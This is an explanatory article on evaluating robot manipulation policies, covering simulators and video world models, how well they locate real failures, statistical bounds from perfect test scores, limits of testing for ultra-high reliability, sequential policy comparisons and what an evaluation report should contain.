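A *physics simulator*, such as the one behind LIBERO, stores the position and velocity of every object, calculates the forces between them in small time steps, and draws the camera images for the policy. Someone has to supply a 3D model of each object and values for its mass and friction. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the paper that introduced SimplerEnv, identifies differences in control and appearance between simulation and reality as the main obstacles. The simulated arm may respond differently to the same command, for example, or the table may look different. *RoboColiseum* (2026) adds that physically plausible values for mass and friction don't guarantee accurate behaviour in a task. To check the simulator's accuracy, testers have to run the same scenes in simulation and on the robot.

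A *video world model* is a neural network trained on recorded video to predict what the cameras will see. It generates the next images from the current ones and the movements the policy has chosen. The policy then chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle repeats. A tester can start from one photograph and add objects with an image editor, without building any 3D models. However, no explicit physics constrains the video, so an object can appear from nowhere. A success checker also has no stored state to read, so a person or a vision-language model has to judge each video, with the errors described earlier.

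*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) reports that current world models take several minutes to generate each video, which is longer than one of Liao and colleagues' real trials. But a tester can generate many videos in parallel. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's comparison of eight policies in 100 hours of computing time on H100 GPUs.

### Correct averages and misplaced failures

Researchers usually check a simulator by testing whether it scores several policies correctly relative to each other. In *RoboWorld*, the correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 for a physics simulator of soft objects.

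A simulator can do well on this check and still predict failures in the wrong scenes. The example below uses two invented policies, C and D, in four equally common kinds of scene. The simulator leaves out glare from low sun, and its gripper is too weak when the arm is stretched out.

| Scene | C, real | C, simulated | D, real | D, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl near, lamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
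| Bowl near, low sun | 20% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Bowl far, lamp | 100% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Bowl far, low sun | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Both averages and the ranking are exactly right. But a developer who relied on the simulator would collect new demonstrations with the bowl far away, which isn't a problem for the real robot, and would never learn about the low sun.

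By contrast, the simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine combinations of scene and task, but its success rates were off by an average of 31.4 percentage points. Such a simulator may be good enough for choosing between policies, but not for estimating how often either one fails.

### Comparing results scene by scene

To find out whether a policy fails in the same scenes in simulation as in reality, a tester has to run it in matching real and simulated scenes and compare the results pair by pair. The share of scenes with the same result is a poor measure when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 2% of scenes in reality and in a completely different 2% in simulation, the results still agree in 96% of scenes.

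Two other measures are more useful. *Recall* is the share of real failures that also occur in the simulator, and *precision* is the share of simulated failures that also occur on the real robot. Both are zero in this example.

Chance limits how closely simulated failures can match real ones. Policy A from the first section fails 2% of the time in every scene, so even two runs on the same real robot would rarely fail in the same scenes. A fair test of a simulator therefore also measures how well two real runs match each other.

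Scenes near the boundary between success and failure matter most, because they determine how large a failure region is. If a policy fails in a 10 cm square of the table in reality, and the simulated boundary lies 2 cm inside the real one on every side, the simulated region has only 36% of the true area. The simulator would still predict the right result for scenes in the middle of the square and far from it.

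### Gemini Robotics policies in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a world model with more than 1,600 real trials. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to produce matching views from four cameras. They ran eight versions of a VLA model for a two-armed robot across five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos.

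The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. Because the scenes were matched, at least some of the predicted failures must have been false alarms.

Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the world model predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce success the least, a different background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If it covers only four changes (small extra objects, large extra objects, background and target object), it is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that well about 7% of the time.

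They measure errors in ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where *Rᵢ* is the real success rate of policy or condition *i*, and *vᵢⱼ* is 1 if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A swap between two nearly equal policies therefore costs little. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends such ranking measures because ordinary correlation is unstable when the real success rates are close together. The value for the four changes was 0.06, which is what a single swap between two conditions 12 points apart would give. Like the correlation, it is calculated from average success rates and doesn't depend on which scenes failed.

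The study's best evidence about individual failures comes from its safety tests. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper into a person's hand in the generated video. When asked to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on the laptop. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. So a world model can reveal real failures that would be dangerous to look for on hardware. However, the paper gives examples without rates, so it doesn't establish the method's recall or precision.

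This system also can't reveal some kinds of failure. Contact with small objects is often unrealistic, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was touching another. A failure that takes more than eight seconds to develop can't appear.

### Nearly identical scenes with different outcomes

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested directly whether world models put the boundary between success and failure in the right place. They changed the position, orientation or size of one object in small steps, such as 4 cm or 20 degrees, and ran the policy ten times at each step in an ordinary physics simulator. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps in RoboTwin and 60 in LIBERO where the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. Since some of these differences could be luck, they measured both scenes of every pair again with ten new rollouts. Finally,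 they ran the same policies in the same scenes in up to seven world models, with ten rollouts each.

If Δ is the true difference in success rate between the two scenes of a pair and Δ′ is the world model's, the *order accuracy* is the share of pairs in which Δ and Δ′ have the same sign, and the *gap error* is the average of |Δ − Δ′|. A world model that predicts no difference gets no credit for order. These are the best results of any world model in RoboTwin, next to those from running the physics simulator a second time:

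| What changed | Best order accuracy | Simulator rerun | Lowest gap error | Simulator rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 45.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% | 49.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 50.0 points | 2.0 points |

In one pair, a policy's success rate at picking up a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was rotated another 20 degrees. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted differences were too small. That figure is high partly because 100 points is the largest possible difference, so any error in predicting a true difference of that size makes the prediction too small.

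With ten rollouts per scene, the reruns could have gap errors as small as 0.5 to 2 points only if, in most scenes, the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The failure regions in these RoboTwin tasks therefore have sharp edges, and Q-DEG can miss such regions.

The world models did even worse in LIBERO, where no order accuracy was above 17.5%. For changes in position, two of them had an order accuracy of zero and the same gap error of 52.8 points, which is probably what a model would get by always predicting no difference. The best one had a gap error of 51.7 points.

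Zhang and colleagues also compared how policies failed. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of rollouts in the physics simulator. In one of the world models, the same policy failed at grasping the block in only 6% of rollouts and at placing it in 46%. Even the world model whose success rates best matched the simulator's across policies (a correlation of 0.60) had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stages at which policies failed.

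The boundary test used a simulator as its reference, so the results show that world models misplace a simulator's failure boundaries. Nobody has run the same test against a real robot. The comparison of failure types and stages did include a real G1 humanoid robot with two tasks. On that robot, the best world model misjudged the frequency of each failure type by about 9 points on average, but the ranking of the world models depended on the task.

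### Why world models get failures wrong

One likely cause is the training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every world model on expert demonstrations, in which failures are presumably rare. In *MiraBench* (2026), a world model received the movements from a recording of a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but generated a realistic video of the carton being lifted. The researchers attribute this to training on mostly successful attempts, which makes success the more typical continuation.

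Adding failures to a world model's training data only partly helps. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh policy failures reduced a world model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's predictions for movements that really succeed. A model that is pessimistic about everything is no better than an optimistic one at finding the boundary between success and failure. For one pair of LIBERO scenes in *WorldFailBench*, three world models predicted 0% success for both, although the true rates were 100% and 70%.

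### Steering a world model towards a bad outcome

When a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, the beans may or may not spill. A world model can generate either outcome, but a tester who generates only a few videos may never see the spill. StressDream (Seo et al.) deliberately searches for the spill.

The world models they use turn random noise into video step by step. When the starting images and movements are fixed, the noise determines the video and therefore the outcome. The tester describes a bad outcome in words, such as spilled beans, and a vision-language model (VLM) estimates the probability that the video matches the description. The score is log P(yes) − log P(no). The computer calculates a small change to the noise that would raise the score, applies it and generates a new video. For robot arms, it does this ten times.

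Without restrictions, this procedure could produce noise unlike anything from the model's training, and the resulting video could show anything. Seo and colleagues therefore penalize noise with unusual statistics. In their robot-arm model, the noise consists of 57,600 random numbers, so its length as a vector should be close to 240, the square root of 57,600. The penalty also keeps the numbers uncorrelated and free of regular patterns.

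In a test on 100 recorded attempts that had failed, steering raised the share of failures that also appeared in the generated video from 54% to 94%. This share is the recall, and a world model that showed a failure every time would score 100%. The false alarm rate matters just as much when failures are rare. If 2% of a robot's movement sequences can fail and the method raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones, only 28% of its alarms are real, even with a recall of 94%.

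Seo and colleagues checked for false alarms with a simulated toy car whose steering sometimes reverses at random, so they could calculate exactly which drives might end in a crash. The method found most of these drives and raised few false alarms, but it raised many more when they removed the penalty on unusual noise. For the robot arm, they give examples instead of a false-alarm rate. The method produced no spill from a closed bag of coffee or an open bag of sticky candy.

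These checks test what is possible in the world model, which may differ from what can really happen. A driving model that had not trained on collisions couldn't generate them even with steering. The method also keeps the starting images and the movements fixed, and searches only for unlucky outcomes that could follow from them. It can reveal that a particular way of dropping the bag is risky, but not that the policy would reach for the wrong bag if the table were a different colour, unless the tester supplies that scene and the movements the policy makes in it.

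### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

If a simulator's success rates are wrong, a tester can measure the error in a few scenes and subtract it. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for doing this with any easily obtained predictions and a small set of true results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots in a version called SureSim.

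The tester runs *n* scenes both on the robot, with scores *yᵢ*, and in the simulator, with scores *sᵢ*. Another *N* scenes run only in the simulator, with scores *sⱼ*. The estimate of the real average is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 93% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 60 other scenes, it succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and 82% on the robot. The simulated success rate is 8 points too high there, so the estimated success rate on the robot across the 2,000 scenes is 93 − 8 = 85%.

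If all the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution, this estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, because the simulated scores cancel on average. Badithela and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that contains the true average with at least the stated probability for any number of trials. A bad simulator only makes the interval wider. The variance of the estimate is

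Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n,

and the first term becomes negligible with enough simulations. The method then beats real trials alone only if Var(y − s) is smaller than Var(y). When real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

Badithela and colleagues tried it with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, for which they generated 3D models from photographs. They used 60 matched real trials or sets of trials at a time:

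| Policy and starting positions | Correlation, real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include one starting position, which was difficult both for the real robot and in the simulator. Once the researchers left it out, the simulated scores no longer predicted which objects and positions would cause trouble in reality. The simulator revealed one broad region of difficulty but none of the finer differences needed to find small failure regions.

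The guarantee is also slightly weaker in practice than in theory. The extra simulated objects came from online collections of 3D models, not from the same source as the real objects, so the assumption of a common distribution holds only roughly. The researchers also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. The correction removes the effect of this adjustment on the average, but the adjustment probably made any failures that depend on lighting harder to find in the simulator.

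### A region that the real trials miss

The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose a policy always fails on the real robot in a region that makes up 1% of scenes, but always succeeds there in the simulator. There is a 55% chance that none of 60 matched scenes falls in that region. If that happens and the simulator is right everywhere else, every difference yᵢ − sᵢ is zero, and the corrected estimate equals the simulator's score, which wrongly counts the region as successes. Running another 50,000 simulations would not reveal the failures, because the policy never fails there in the simulator.

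The confidence interval is still valid because it allows for errors that the 60 scenes didn't reveal. If the simulator and robot agree in all 60 scenes, the zero-failure bound still allows for disagreements in up to 4.9% of all scenes. But the interval doesn't show where those disagreements might be. Even if one of the 60 scenes falls in the region, the formula lowers the average by 1.7 points and treats the error as if spread over all scenes.

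Checking the failures a simulator predicts therefore takes much less work than looking for those it misses. A tester can take 30 scenes in which the simulated policy fails, recreate them on a real table and learn within an hour or so whether most of the failures are real. Finding a small failure region that the simulator lacks can still take thousands of random real trials, as many as without a simulator. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where simulator and reality differ most. This could reduce the number considerably, but only if the tester has some idea where the simulator is wrong, for example with glare, soft packaging or very small objects.

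## What can an evaluator conclude from a passing score?

Suppose a robot succeeds in putting a bowl on a plate in all 500 trials of a test, each starting from a newly drawn scene. A reader could conclude any of five things, from weakest to strongest: that the policy worked in those 500 scenes, that its failure rate on the test distribution is below some bound, that no failure region above a certain probability exists in that distribution, that its failure rate in use is below a bound, or that the robot is safe to sell. Each conclusion needs a premise that the weaker ones don't.

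### The policy passed these scenes

This claim is about past trials and assumes only that the 500 verdicts are right. A second person can support it by checking recordings of a random sample of the successes. It fails if the success checker has a defect or if people disagree about what counts as success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three researchers who watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two thought the robot had failed and one thought it had succeeded.

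One success also doesn't show that the policy would succeed in the same scene again.

### Its failure rate on the test distribution is below a bound

If a policy succeeds in all 500 trials, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 0.6% at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the scenes were drawn independently from the test distribution and the policy and setup stayed the same throughout. A tester can support these conditions by publishing the scene generator and drawing every scene before the session. If the 500 trials were ten rollouts in each of 50 scenes, the scenes were not all independent draws, and the bound could be as weak as 5.8%, the value for 50 trials.

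*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds of this kind for behaviour-cloned policies, which learn by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers advise testers to write down the sampling rule and the number of trials before starting. The bounds' assumptions are violated if the sun sets during the session, because the later scenes come from a different distribution, or if the tester continues until the results look good. A policy that fails in 1% of scenes will eventually succeed 500 times in a row, after about 15,000 trials on average. A tester who reported only that run would wrongly claim a failure rate below 0.6%.

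Vincent and colleagues use a tighter bound than the Clopper-Pearson bound. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. After a perfect score of 500 successes in 500 trials, though, the upper bound on the failure rate can be anywhere from 0.6% down to 0, depending on the random number, and it is exactly 0 one time in 20. The method is still right in 95% of tests overall, but 500 trials can't show that a policy never fails. For a perfect score, the plain zero-failure bound is better to report.

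### No failure region above a given probability exists

To rule out failure regions, a tester must also assume how often the policy fails inside them. If it always fails there, 500 successes rule out any region with a probability above 0.6%. If it fails half the time, the limit rises to 1.2%, and if it fails one time in five, to 3%. The limit applies to all the regions combined, since together they can't contribute more than the total failure rate, so 500 successes could still leave five separate regions of 0.1% each.

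Excluding a single failure region of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 50 hours at a minute per trial. An adversarial search may need fewer trials, but a search that finds nothing is evidence only if it would have found such a region. A tester could check this by deliberately making the policy fail in small parts of scene space and counting how many the search finds. This check can mislead if the policy's real failure regions are harder to find than the planted ones, for example because they are narrower.

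### Its failure rate in use is below a bound

This claim needs a premise about how the scenes in use differ from those in the test. Suppose that a share *u* of the scenes in use could never have come up in the test, and that every other scene is at most *c* times as common in use as in the test. If *F* is the failure rate on the test distribution, then

failure rate in use ≤ u + cF.

At worst, the policy fails in every untested scene, which make up a share *u* of deployment, and reweighting the tested scenes multiplies their failure rate *F* by at most *c*. The overall failure rate is therefore at most *u* + *cF*. With *u* = 5%, *c* = 3 and *F* at most 0.6%, the bound is 6.8%. More trials can reduce only the 1.8 points that come from *F*.

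A tester can estimate *u* and *c* by recording scenes in a sample of real homes and checking how many of them the generator could have produced. The estimates fail if conditions change afterwards. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, the policy failed in all eight trials from the same initial conditions. If its success rate had still been 65%, eight failures in eight trials would have occurred about once in 4,400 such tests. The researchers suspect a change in conditions but don't identify which one.

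Vincent and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about how conditions have changed, testers have to run the policy in the new conditions rather than predict its performance from earlier results. They consider intuition a poor guide to how much a change will matter. In simulation, a lime green can and a beige floor seriously harmed one policy's performance, while a blue cube hardly affected another's.

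A real robot running a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with only objects of other colours. The lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could therefore use the robot where there are no other red objects. Each bound applies only to the condition that its trials sampled, so every new condition requires another set of trials. If the imagined 500 trials had been split evenly between ten conditions, the perfect score would only show that the failure rate is at most 5.8% in each.

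### It is safe to deploy

Safety depends on what happens when the robot fails, how often people use it and how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a robot does 100 tasks a day and fails at most 0.6% of the time in use. That allows up to 219 failures a year. If one failure in 100 hurts someone or breaks something valuable, there could be about two harmful events a year per robot, or about 2,200 for 1,000 robots. The 500 successful trials provide no evidence about how often failures cause harm, because none of the trials failed.

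A successful rollout can also be harmful. In the RedVLA tests, many unsafe rollouts completed the task. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' evaluations, collisions with other objects did not count as failures. To support a safety claim, a tester would need separate records of collisions and contact forces, tests with people and hazards nearby, and evidence that the arm's physical limits work.

How much risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

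### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

If the safety limit for a household robot is one injury per ten million tasks, an evaluator needs 30 million trials without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the robot meets it, by the rule of three. At a minute per trial, that takes 57 years.

Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

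Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, six stages of repair reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. An article on the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which, again by the rule of three, takes 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need decades or even centuries to cover the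 distance.

Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a prediction. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for a time *t₀* without a failure, the probability that it will run for another time *t* without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a policy has run for time *t₀* without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t₀* without failing is one half. Roughly the same is true of trials, so after 500 successes there is about a 50% chance that the next 500 will all succeed.

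The main reply is that testers usually know something beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula includes this prior belief, and in the simplest case good evidence from before the test counts as extra trials without a failure. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials. This takes 2,995 successes without prior evidence, but only 500 if the prior evidence is worth 2,495. But that evidence alone would make the tester 92% sure, so the 500 trials add only three percentage points, and the conclusion depends mostly on how good the prior evidence is.

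Littlewood and Strigini consider several sources of such evidence and find them weak for software. If a development method has worked in all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. It is also hard to measure whether a new program is similar enough to the old ones for their record to count. It is similarly hard to measure whether two versions of a learned policy are alike enough for one's record to count for the other.

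A structured argument divides the claim into parts and supports each one separately. For example, a robot might hurt someone only if the policy makes a wrong movement and a separate monitor fails to stop the arm. If the policy fails 0.6% of the time, the monitor fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.006% of the time. Showing a rate that low directly would take about 50,000 trials. If the failures are not independent, for example because glare from low sun affects both the policy and the monitor, they could fail together as often as 0.6% of the time.

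It is often wrong to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for every version. A mechanical limit on the arm's force is therefore a better safeguard than a second camera-based system, because glare can affect both camera-based systems but not the mechanical limit.

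In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what evidence can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how confident the evaluator needs to be. Simulation now makes much longer tests possible, but then the main doubt is whether the simulated test and its verdicts are correct. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) add that more evidence can increase confidence but will rarely remove all doubt.

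These arguments concern very rare failures. Fifty hours of trials are enough to show that a robot drops a bowl less than once in 1,000 tasks, but not that it almost never injures anyone.

### Equal scores, different failures

Two policies with nearly the same success rate can have different weaknesses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray, running each one twice from ten starting arrangements. One succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. When the lower-scoring policy failed, it was usually because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The other policy picked up the bar every time but sometimes didn't put it on the tray.

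| Starting arrangement | Successes of G in two trials | Successes of P in two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 2 each | 2 each |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 each | 2 each |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

In these paired results, arrangement 6 was the only one where both policies failed every time, so the difficulty there may not be specific to either policy. P failed both trials on three arrangements and passed every other trial. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 20 trials, this pattern would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so P's failures very probably depend on the arrangement. The evidence is much weaker for G, whose seven failures came from five arrangements.

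If both policies succeed in all 500 trials, pairing the results adds nothing, because there are no failures to compare.

### Comparing policies with few trials

Developers often only want to know which of two policies is better. The usual statistical tests require them to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a developer runs 50 trials per policy and, if the difference isn't significant, runs 50 more per policy and tests again. If the policies are equally good and each test has a 5% error rate, this procedure will wrongly find a difference about 8% of the time.

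Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, solve this with STEP, a method that allows a decision after every pair of trials. If the evidence is still weak when the planned trials run out, the comparison ends without a decision.

STEP works only for results that are either success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed N-SCORE, which also accepts graded scores. In each round, the old policy and the new one each run once and receive scores *r₀* and *r₁* between 0 and 1. A measure of evidence, *X*, starts at 1 and is multiplied after every round by

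1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses before the round. If the new policy is no better than the old one, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as *X* reaches 20.

With ξ = 0.5, *X* grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss are enough for a decision.

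Snyder and colleagues applied these methods to existing results comparing a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch:

| | Full plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 rollouts | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five real-robot tasks | 500 rollouts | 376 | 286 |

The savings depend on how many trials the full plan included, and Snyder and colleagues call its 50 real trials per policy and task arbitrary. An older sequential method needed only 260 real rollouts with partial credit. Most of the savings therefore seem to come from stopping early and using partial credit, rather than from anything specific to N-SCORE.

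Partial credit also makes the test compare policies by their average progress instead of how often they finish the task. A policy that always does 90% of a task but never finishes it will score higher than one that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing.

A comparison that quickly finds the better policy gives little evidence about rare failures. One simulated comparison ended after ten trials per policy. When both policies are good, most rounds are ties and the comparison takes much longer. Distinguishing success rates of 98% and 99% takes around 1,700 trials per policy under N-SCORE's formula, even with the best constant ξ.

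Like the zero-failure bound, N-SCORE requires independent trials from a fixed distribution. Snyder and colleagues also used it on RoboArena results, but evaluators there choose their own scenes, so it is doubtful that those trials meet the requirement.

### When a result stops being valid

A test result applies only to the version of the policy that the tester ran. Retraining can cause new failures on tasks the policy used to do well, as happened with the VLA models retrained on Q-DEG's scenes. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad software repair can do, and that only a long run without failures can show that a repair did none.

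Suppose the policy had failed once in the 500 trials. The developers retrain it, rerun the failed scene successfully and report 500 successes out of 500. But the retrained policy has completed only one of those trials. If retraining made no scene worse, the old policy's upper bound of about 0.9% on the failure rate still applies. To check this, the developers need fresh scenes from the whole test distribution, because retesting the repaired region doesn't show how the retrained policy performs on other scenes.

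Testing many versions and reporting only the best one also weakens a result. Suppose developers save ten versions of a policy, each with a 0.5% failure rate, and test each version on its own 500 random scenes. A single version has an 8% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is 57%. To allow for choosing the best of *k* versions, a tester can replace 0.05 in the zero-failure bound with 0.05/*k*, which raises the bound for ten versions from 0.6% to about 1.05%.

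This correction is valid only if the versions were fixed before the test. If developers instead study the failures and keep adjusting the policy to the same scenes, they need a set of scenes that they haven't used for any earlier decision, and they can use it only once.

### What a report should contain

Kress-Gazit and colleagues criticize papers that give a success rate with little or no information about how the researchers obtained it. They recommend that one person define success before the test and another score the trials. Policies being compared should alternate within the same session, and the evaluator should not know which one is running. The report should describe the starting conditions and how they relate to the training data, as well as common and surprising failures.

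A success percentage is more informative when reported with the number of trials. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which left an estimated 11% probability that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, that probability would fall almost to zero.

A report on the imagined test could combine these recommendations with the methods from later studies:

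| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | One version, fixed before the test; no earlier version ran on these scenes |
| Success | Bowl on the plate, gripper open, no other object knocked over; a second person checked 100 recordings |
| Scene distribution | Bowl anywhere in a 60 by 40 cm area, camera up to 3 cm from its usual position, lamp at five brightness levels; generator and random seed published |
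| Scenes and repeats | 500 distinct scenes, one rollout each; number fixed in advance |
| Interval | Failure rate between 0 and 0.6%, with 95% confidence |
| Search effort | 3,200 simulated rollouts; 14 failing scenes found, of which 9 also failed on the real robot |
| Failures by location | None in the random trials; all 9 confirmed failures had the bowl at the left edge and the camera low, a combination found in about 0.2% of test scenes |
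| Untested factors | Direct sunlight, transparent bowls, people within reach of the arm |

The confirmed failures are consistent with the perfect score, because 500 random scenes have a 37% chance of missing a region with a probability of 0.2%. They don't count towards the failure rate, since those scenes came from a deliberate search, not random sampling. Knowing where the failures occur, an owner whose camera sits low can keep the bowl away from the left edge. The 0.6% bound doesn't apply in a sunny kitchen, because sunlight wasn't tested.
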